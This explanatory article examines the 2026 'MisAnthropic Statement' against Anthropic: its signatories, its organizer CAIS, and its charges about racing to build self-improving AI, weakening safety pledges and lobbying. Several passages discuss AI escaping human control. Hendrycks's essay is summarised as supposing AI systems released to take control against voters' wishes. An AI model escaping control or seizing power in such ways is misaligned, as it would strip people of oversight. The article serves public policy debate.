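# The Signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement against Anthropic

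## What the statement says, who organized it and how the list grew

The MisAnthropic Statement is a three-sentence text against Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the statement and put it online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, as well as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the heads of several AI safety groups. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc, whose members want to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The title plays on "misanthropic", an insult that Elon Musk had already used against the company.

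Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and has long presented itself as the more safety-minded developer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need and when the company would slow or stop. Anthropic has also warned the public about where its own work may lead, above all about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The fear is that each generation would speed up the next until people could no longer follow or check the process. In 2026 Anthropic published a paper on the subject, "When AI builds itself", by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, the paper called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries in developing the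 most advanced models.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026 prompted the statement. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of CAIS's newsletter, puts the money raised at more than $81 billion and the initial valuation at $1.5 trillion. It was the largest IPO on record and the first by a company that works only on AI. A photograph in *Anthropic CEO Denies Wanting to Surrender Human Free Will to AI* (Dellinger, 2026) shows Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaking at the Nasdaq's New York site that day.

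### The text

*The MisAnthropic Statement* runs to 69 words, which contain seven assertions:

1. Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control".
2. It nevertheless "races to build it first".
3. It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.
4. It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
5. It has lobbied for "self-serving regulation".
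6. It "is not a safe AI company".
7. "We must reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", which it presents as serving the greater good.

Anyone can check documents to see whether Anthropic has issued such warnings, changed its pledges and lobbied on particular bills. Whether it "races", and whether its talk of safety is "branding", depends partly on its motives. A developer might move fast because it expects less careful rivals to get there first otherwise, and it might believe everything it says about safety. The last two assertions are judgments, and a reader could accept all the facts before them without agreeing.

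In the opening sentence, the signatories accuse Anthropic of inconsistency for pursuing recursive self-improvement while considering it dangerous. They do not say there that it is dangerous themselves, so a person who thinks the danger is remote, or that talk of it is mostly marketing, can endorse that sentence without contradicting themselves.

The signatories also ask for very little. Their one call to action is to "reject" an attempt to amass power, and they do not specify who should reject it or how. They do not demand a law, a pause in development or a boycott of Claude, nor do they tell investors to avoid the shares or employees to resign.

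On the website, a one-sentence introduction above the signed text explains why the statement targets only Anthropic. It concedes that Anthropic "and its rivals" are all racing to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. But according to the introduction, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. A short lead-in then presents the signatories as having endorsed "the following statement", meaning the three sentences in quotation marks. Those sentences don't compare Anthropic with any other company, so a signature doesn't imply a judgement that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI, Google or xAI.

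### The organizer

CAIS gave two accounts of its role. Its press release of 18 November, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), describes CAIS as joining "a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the newsletter that CAIS had led the statement. Other evidence supports the newsletter's account. Both contact addresses on the statement's website, one for journalists and one for everyone else, belong to CAIS, and Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) named CAIS as the organizer the day after publication.

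The press release understated CAIS's role, though it was not false, since an organizer can also sign. The website understates it too, naming CAIS only in those addresses and in the title of Dan Hendrycks, its executive director, who is last on the list. A visitor could easily take CAIS for one of many members of a coalition.

CAIS probably gathered most of the first names by invitation, as organizers of open letters usually do. If so, the mix reflects CAIS's choices as well as the signatories' opinions, and it is weaker evidence of a broad objection to Anthropic than if dozens of prominent people had backed the text unprompted. Each of them still had to agree to sign, and to do so beside people they would normally oppose. Hendrycks used this to promote the statement, telling the press that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

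### How a name gets on the list

Anyone can sign through a form on the website by giving a full name and an email address; a title and an affiliation are optional. CAIS then sends an email to confirm the signature. This shows that somebody controls the address, but not that they are who they claim to be, and the signing page mentions no other check. A false entry for one of the well-known people at the top would soon draw a denial, so identity checks matter more for the many lesser-known names added later.

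Unlike many open letters, the statement does not say that affiliations are for identification only, but its form takes the signatures of individuals and offers institutions no way to sign. The word "Harvard" appears in ten of the titles on the first list, which the website showed on 18 November, before the public sign-ups. Those titles identify the signatories without committing Harvard to anything. A personal signature is harder to separate from an organization's when the signatory runs the organization. Three leaders of PauseAI groups signed, and so did three officers of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. The press release treats Hendrycks's signature as that of CAIS itself.

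### The count

The first list has 92 names. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), a Swiss news report, put the count at about 430 by the evening of 19 November, the day of the IPO. On 22 November *El manifiesto misantrópico* (Alvy, 2026), a Spanish blog post, named five signatories and counted at least 745 others, for a total of at least 750. On 24 November Hiscott and Hendrycks gave the total as more than 1,000. The list therefore gained roughly 340 names in its first day or so and somewhat over 100 a day after that. These rates are rough estimates because the counts come from different people at different hours.

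Anyone with an email address can sign, so the total mostly reflects how widely the link was shared. But the later signatories include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known researchers on AI risk. He is one of the five people Alvy named, and he is not on the first list.

The table below groups the people on the first list by the role that comes first in their title on the website, counting each person once. If the title gives no field, the table uses the person's known field. The only exception is Max Tegmark. His title begins with his MIT professorship, but the table counts him with the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs.

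| Group | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organizations and groups campaigning on harms from technology | 26 | Max Tegmark, Nate Soares, Tristan Harris, Holly Elmore |
| Mathematics and statistics | 13 | Peter Scholze, James Maynard, David Mumford |
| Technology companies, investors, engineers and open-source bodies | 11 | Thomas Wolf, Guillaume Verdon, George Hotz |
| Computer science and AI research | 8 | Judea Pearl, Thomas Dietterich, Stephen Casper |
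| Natural science, medicine and psychology | 8 | Sheldon Glashow, Steven Pinker, George Church |
| Law, economics and social science | 8 | Oliver Hart, Lawrence Lessig, Katharina Pistor |
| Writers, journalists and advocates for authors and artists | 8 | Joanne Harris, Rutger Bregman, Mary Rasenberger |
| Philosophy | 7 | Jeff McMahan, Thomas Metzinger, Huw Price |
| Politics and other campaigns | 3 | Bill McKibben, Baburam Bhattarai, Robert Creamer |
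| Total | 92 | |

Some signatories could be placed in a different row. Rumman Chowdhury is counted under technology because she runs a company, though she became known for her work in AI ethics. Several of the computer science academics work on AI safety, and a looser rule would put them in the first row. No reasonable sorting would change the overall proportions much. Academics are 44 of the 92 signatories even without those who run safety groups, and more than a quarter of the signatories work for organizations that had already campaigned on AI or on harms from technology. Constantin wrote that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI, which fairly describes the extremes. But the list looked so odd because it included people known for wanting AI sooner, such as Verdon, and they are a small part of the technology row.

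### The 2023 statement and the uses of brevity

CAIS had done something similar in 2023, when it published the *Statement on AI Risk*. That statement, a single 22-word sentence, holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Four Anthropic co-founders signed it: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president), Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. At least sixteen of the signatories are also on the first list of 2026, including Tegmark, Hendrycks, the law professor Laurence Tribe and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI.

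The Center for AI Safety explained on the page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that it kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make that easier. It also wanted experts who took the risk seriously to see how many others did. For both purposes, the number and standing of the signatories mattered more than the details of the text.

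A short statement is easier to get signed because a signature covers the whole text, and each further claim is another reason to refuse. If nine in ten of the people an organizer approaches would accept any given claim, and their doubts about each claim were independent, fewer than half would sign a text with seven claims. Real doubts are not independent, since someone who already distrusts Anthropic will probably accept all seven, but adding claims still reduces the number of people willing to sign. Proposed remedies tend to deter the most people, because those who agree that something is wrong often want opposite things done about it.

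By this standard, the MisAnthropic Statement is less economical than its 2023 predecessor. It is three times as long and accuses one company by name, while the earlier statement named a risk and blamed nobody. Executives of AI companies could sign the earlier statement with little harm to themselves. Neither statement proposes a remedy. The MisAnthropic Statement also doesn't have its signatories assert that advanced AI is dangerous, as the earlier one did, and this is probably the main reason accelerationists could sign it.

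These omissions leave the statement open to the objection that it is vague, most clearly in the phrase "self-serving regulation." An accelerationist is likely to read it as a complaint about regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage, and to conclude that Anthropic has asked for too much regulation. But CAIS's announcement, as Constantin reported, accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which is a complaint about too little regulation. CAIS and an accelerationist could therefore both endorse the phrase without agreeing on any bill.

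"Safe AI company" is hardly more precise. It could mean a company whose AI systems are safe, or one that the public can safely trust with power. The relevant evidence is the models' behaviour under the first reading and the management's conduct under the second. The signed text does not name the pledges that Anthropic weakened or give a date.

An accusation against a named company needs more precision than a general warning does, because the company has to be able to answer it. Some looseness is defensible in a 69-word statement, and CAIS did give particulars in its announcement, including a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. But the other signatories endorsed only the statement's three sentences, so Hart's name on the list is no evidence of what he thinks about the February change, or even that he had heard of it.

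A reader needs a stated reason, meaning one the person gave in public for signing, to know why someone signed. Where there is none, the person's earlier work and known positions can suggest an inferred reason, but it can easily be wrong because people can accept the statement on such different grounds.

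## The charges against Anthropic and how they hold up

In the announcement accompanying the statement, CAIS accused Anthropic of promoting recursive self-improvement to investors while warning the public about it, weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic doesn't deny most of the underlying facts but disputes CAIS's interpretation of them. Its lobbying record is more mixed than the charge suggests.

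### Racing to build self-improving AI

CAIS's complaint, as Constantin reported it, is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to stock-market investors as a core advantage.

The warnings are easy to find. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% or higher chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he and Marina Favaro wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. They gave no date for the final step, "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train new models themselves.

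They also reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of the paper. Writing code is only part of building a model, so these figures overstate how close the loop is to closing. But Anthropic was clearly helping to advance the process it was warning about.

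Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Its cover describes the company's purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, in humanity's long-term interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through the filing for passages on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

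The filing contains warnings too. Six of its nine safety risk factors concern AI itself, including recursive self-improvement, weapons development and cyberattacks, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business report. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings are weak evidence of candour, because US law requires companies to disclose material risks in a prospectus, and they tend to list them generously since shareholders can sue over an omission. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

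"Core advantage" may be slightly too strong, because telling investors that the company will fall behind without self-improvement presents it more as a necessity than as a lead it already has. But either way, investors learn that Anthropic intends to pursue self-improvement, which is most of what CAIS alleges.

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to saying that the company also wants to be first. He was writing a long public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and predated his call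 for a slowdown that autumn. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment better. His main argument was that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. He wrote that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

Anthropic can ask everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone without contradicting itself, just as a government can want a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until the others sign. But its position is sound only if its own restraint would change little, because rivals would soon build the same systems with less care. If Anthropic's progress also makes those rivals hurry, it is creating some of the danger it cites as a reason to keep going. Nobody has measured how much its progress hurries them, but it would be surprising if there were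 no effect, since according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic's models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks in July 2026.

The first charge therefore accurately describes what Anthropic does. Whether that makes Anthropic hypocritical depends on whether one accepts the argument about rivals.

### The weakened pledges

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required safeguards against misuse and theft of the models at each level. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training stronger models or delay their release if its models became more capable faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. The pause or delay would last until the safeguards caught up.

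Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, understood the pledge in much the same way. In remarks excerpted in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she said that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the change, says Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Calvin says more narrowly, and probably more exactly, that Anthropic dropped its *unilateral* commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

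Anthropic replaced the promise mostly with disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and a long chapter on Risk Reports, with rules for publishing them and having outsiders review them. An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Time* reported when version 3.0 came out that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders both considered the company to be ahead in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic's own leaders judge both conditions, which are hard to meet together. In a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, no company is clearly ahead.

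The new policy is better than the old one in some respects. The public could learn more about a model from a Risk Report with an outside reviewer than from a safety level. But the new policy gives outsiders much less to hold Anthropic to. A reader of the 2023 text could work out in advance what the company had promised to do if its safeguards fell behind, and could accuse it of a breach if it carried on.

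Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had argued for the change, defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing for himself and not for the company. He expected people to be upset, but wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The exception in the 2023 text was narrower. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, not ordinary commercial competition. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy bound the company.

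Anthropic cited competition and politics as reasons for the change. Futurism quoted its reference to an "anti-regulatory political climate", meaning that laws that might have held rivals to similar rules had not passed. Amodei told Calvin that the company needed flexibility. Heidy Khlaaf, also of the AI Now Institute, gave a less generous explanation in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, calling the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

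The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* objected at the time to where such reasoning leads. It described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen further. Anthropic had originally hoped for the reverse, that one company's strict policy would pressure the others to match it. Anthropic said this had not happened to the extent it needed.

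Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the statement's word "quietly" does not fit the February change. Anthropic announced the new version, Karnofsky published a long defence of it, a co-founder gave *Time* an interview, and CAIS covered the change in its own newsletter.

The word "quietly" fits an earlier change better. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the third safety level, which no longer required the company to be able to stop theft by insiders with access to the systems that handle its models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. The policy's changelog listed the change, but few people noticed until Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements. CAIS's announcement, as Constantin reported it, refers to the February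 change instead.

Another point supports the adverb. In September 2026, when a departing researcher accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic cited the policy in its defence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out "when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That description may be the newspaper's own rather than Anthropic's. If so, the old idea of the policy had persisted through seven months of public debate, and Anthropic still benefited from it.

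Calvin raised a related point that drew less attention. He wrote that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. That matters for recursive self-improvement because a model can help build its successor inside the company long before the public sees either. Amodei defended this document too as necessary for flexibility.

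### Lobbying

By "self-serving regulation" CAIS means weakening bills that would constrain Anthropic, while accelerationists are likelier to mean rules that burden its rivals.

The case for CAIS's reading begins with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most expensive AI models. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue before any harm occurred if their precautions were inadequate. CAIS is an interested party because its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill.

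Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 as it stood. In a letter of 23 July 2024 it offered support if the legislature amended the bill. Its main requests were these:

- The state should be able to act before a catastrophe only against a developer that had no safety plan, did not follow its plan or lied about it, or in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk.
- If a catastrophe did occur, courts should weigh the quality of the developer's safety plan in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.
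- The legislature should drop the new state agency that was to oversee frontier models.

Legislators adopted several of these changes in August, including the removal of the agency. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Anthropic did lobby to weaken an AI safety bill, and it succeeded. It also ended up closer to supporting the bill than its main competitors OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all opposed it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. The amendments may also have improved the bill's chances by giving moderate legislators a reason to vote for it, though that would hardly satisfy someone who believed the original text was needed.

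Anthropic looks more supportive of regulation in the following year. In June 2025 Amodei argued in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which much of the industry wanted. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that month. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, when backing AI regulation was politically risky for the company.

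The most concrete evidence against Anthropic came on 16 October 2026, when *Politico* published details of a confidential draft for a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test the models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

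The figures of $1 billion and 50 people resemble those in SB 53, but California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model. The draft also requires the danger to be "imminent", a limit similar to one Anthropic requested from California in its letter of July 2024. A danger from recursive self-improvement might build up over several generations of models without ever being imminent in the ordinary sense, so this limit could exclude the case that Anthropic warns about most.

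Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would displace so much state law.

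The idea of overriding state law did not originate with Anthropic. Trahan and Obernolte had proposed a three-year override in a June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group had criticized them for doing too little about advanced AI. But by early December, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act left stronger state laws in place, the newsletter *Transformer* reported.

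Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded for the company, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation at length. Cimino wrote that the company had been promoting the underlying ideas for months and that congressional offices had wanted to see them as legislative text. The draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing development were still too new to put into a bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the draft. Amodei later counted the episode among those Anthropic could have handled better.

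The evidence is thinner for the other meaning of the phrase, rules that burden rivals. Anthropic has backed US export controls on advanced chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei counts this among the company's costly choices for safety, and it may be that as well as a burden on rivals. The domestic rules Anthropic has supported would bind Anthropic too, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small firms avoid them. A rich developer can still absorb compliance costs more easily than a poorer one, but that is true of nearly all regulation and proves little about why Anthropic wants it.

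The record therefore supports CAIS's reading better than the accelerationists'. On SB 1047 and in the October draft, Anthropic pushed for less government power over model releases than safety advocates wanted. "Self-serving" is fair to the extent that Anthropic would benefit from limits on that power, but so would every other large developer. CAIS's charge also leaves out that Anthropic backed SB 53 and opposed the federal ban on state laws, unlike much of its industry.

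### Anthropic's general defence

Anthropic seems not to have replied to the statement directly, though a remark in an interview or a social media post could easily have been missed. Both before and since, it has defended its strategy as a whole. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published ten days after the statement, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In September, according to City AM, Anthropic claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

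Amodei made the same case more fully in his reply to Calvin. He listed decisions from the past year that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, among them strict blocks on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model, a clash with the US Department of War, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The argument is that a company using safety only as a brand would have avoided such losses. Mowshowitz accepted that the losses were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced several of the decisions. Anthropic may also recover some of the money, because a reputation for safety is valuable to a company that sells to cautious businesses.

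Anthropic can also point to its employees' support for "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of several AI developers published in July 2026. The letter asks the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI development. A GitHub user copied the list of signatories on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the 1,134 signatories at that time, 533 (47%) worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Amodei, Clark and three other Anthropic co-founders signed.

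These numbers are good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common inside Anthropic, but they do little to show that its staff approve of the company's response. Jacob Coxon, who is also on the list, resigned in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction. On the day of the IPO, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement.

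Coxon's resignation drew a lot of public attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of leading AI companies, including Amodei, called for a slowdown within days of the resignation. Amodei opposed a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

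This plan goes well beyond the October draft. Its waiting period would apply directly to recursive self-improvement, which the draft barely touched. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", so within a few weeks Anthropic had been accused of "self-serving regulation" in both senses of the phrase. But Anthropic has not promised to follow the plan on its own. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as committing the company only to the embedded evaluators, while the rest would wait until the whole industry had to comply.

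Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, attacked this part of the defence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (written as So8res, 2026), he said he had no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one can build it more safely than the competition. But he argued that a company that does so has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei's November plan counts in the company's favour by that standard, but the October draft counts heavily against it.

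### Which faults the rivals share

OpenAI is just as openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported that OpenAI also sponsored a conference on the subject in San Francisco in 2026, and that one startup in the field, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised $650 million.

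Weak or conditional pledges are also common. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, said in WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn* that xAI has the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board". Three of Anthropic's largest competitors opposed SB 1047 altogether rather than asking for amendments in return for support.

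The website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* says it singles out Anthropic because no other AI company presents itself as a safety company, which is roughly true in 2026. But some of the signatories' allies have argued that the tactic is older. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, two of whose leaders signed the statement, accuses OpenAI of having used the same technique for years. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would reduce America's lead over China. ControlAI's title refers to Anthropic's June 2026 paper, which many readers took as a call for a pause. The passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* is more cautious, saying that Anthropic wanted the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

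Singling out Anthropic makes sense if the complaint is about misplaced trust. Investors, recruits and legislators may give the company credit that they would never give xAI, and if the credit is undeserved, someone should tell them. The choice would be much harder to defend as a claim that Anthropic is the most dangerous developer. The criticism also falls hardest on the company that has said the most about the risks, because a developer that publishes no warnings and makes no pledges can't be accused of betraying them. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less.

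## AI safety researchers and campaigners who signed

Most of the 26 people on the first list who work for AI safety organizations and campaign groups share Anthropic's fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Some of them think no company should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) now, so they would oppose Anthropic even if it had kept every promise. Others object that Anthropic has broken promises, and several hold both views. Anthropic could in principle answer the second objection while it kept building, but only stopping would satisfy the first.

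### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, is a machine learning researcher who created MMLU, an exam that AI developers used for years to compare language models. He said he signed because of the threat from a company that has persuaded itself that "its own dominance is the greater good", a remark Constantin quoted the day after publication. He attributed this worry to every signatory, though each may have had other worries too.

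On this view, sincerity is no defence, because people who believe that the world's safety depends on their winning can excuse almost anything that helps them win. The accusation of "safety branding" is different, since it suggests a sales technique.

Hendrycks had developed the idea two months earlier in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay for AI Frontiers, an online magazine that CAIS launched. He was attacking total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the largest sum of wellbeing, counting every sentient being equally. Under this theory, if AI systems can feel, their wellbeing counts as much as ours. If they can also get far more pleasure than we do from the same resources, and exist in far greater numbers, the largest sum comes from giving them nearly everything. Few utilitarians would say they want humans to die out, but Hendrycks thinks some would risk it to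 keep such a future possible, for instance by releasing AI systems that could take control after voters had decided to keep humans in charge.

Hendrycks writes that Anthropic has "the strongest concentration of utilitarians" in the industry. His evidence is mostly personal connections. Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. These ties show where some of Anthropic's leaders got their ideas, but they are weak evidence of what those leaders would do in the situation Hendrycks describes. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

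The essay predates the statement, so any reason for signing drawn from it is an inference. But the phrase "the greater good" appears in the essay, in the statement's last sentence and in Hendrycks's comment to the press, and the essay is probably the best guide to what he means by it. The essay also helps explain how he could sign beside Guillaume Verdon. In it, Hendrycks criticizes Verdon by name for wanting to follow "the will of the universe" towards greater intelligence, even if that means leaving the human form behind. But he considers utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists, because utilitarians have more influence inside AI companies and their views sound kinder.

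Hendrycks has had ties to Anthropic's competitors. He became the safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI when it launched in 2023, and in 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He has said that he takes a one-dollar salary and holds no equity in xAI, to avoid a conflict of interest. In 2025 he wrote a paper on national strategy for superintelligence with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive and now in charge of AI at Meta.

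Money is unlikely to have been his motive. In 2024, when opponents of the California bill SB 1047 said he stood to profit from it through Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded, he gave up his stake. But an unpaid adviser can still have loyalties, and the statement's website gives only his CAIS title. If he was still advising xAI in November 2026, the website should have mentioned it, because the statement names Anthropic and leaves out its competitors. The tie is relevant to the choice of target, though not to whether Anthropic weakened its pledges, which anyone can check.

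### The researchers

Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, cited recklessness and "serial dishonesty". The charge of dishonesty goes further than the statement he signed, which accuses Anthropic of branding and of quietly weakening its pledges, but not of lying.

Casper's research suggests why honesty would matter so much to him. In 2024 he was the lead author of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues that auditors cannot judge a model properly only from its answers to their questions. They also need to examine its inner workings and know how the company trained it. Companies rarely allow this, so outsiders have to rely on what a developer tells them about its models.

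Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects on both grounds. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis about superintelligence. He criticizes Anthropic alone for doing too little to change the circumstances it uses as an excuse. On the book's website, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* credits Amodei with being open about the dangers, but calls it "disingenuous" for him to compare AI with cars and airplanes when he puts the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10–25%. The criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei was arguing that AI models should have to pass safety tests as cars and airplanes do, though no regulator would certify an airplane with those odds.

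David Krueger, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who founded the campaign group Evitable, disputes the premise of Anthropic's defence, that if a company does not build the technology, somebody else will. In testimony to Canadian legislators, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Krueger called it a mistake to think that nobody can stop the race. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialized chips and the energy to run them. If nobody could get those, he said, the race would not continue "at anything like the current pace".

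If Krueger is right, leading the race is no longer the lesser evil, because there is a third option besides building superintelligence and letting someone worse build it. Anthropic could reply that it can't restrict the world's chip supply alone and that it has backed export controls. But those controls are meant to keep China behind, while Krueger wants to stop everyone. His testimony was not about the statement, so this reason for signing is also inferred.

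The earlier careers of other researchers on the first list point in several directions:

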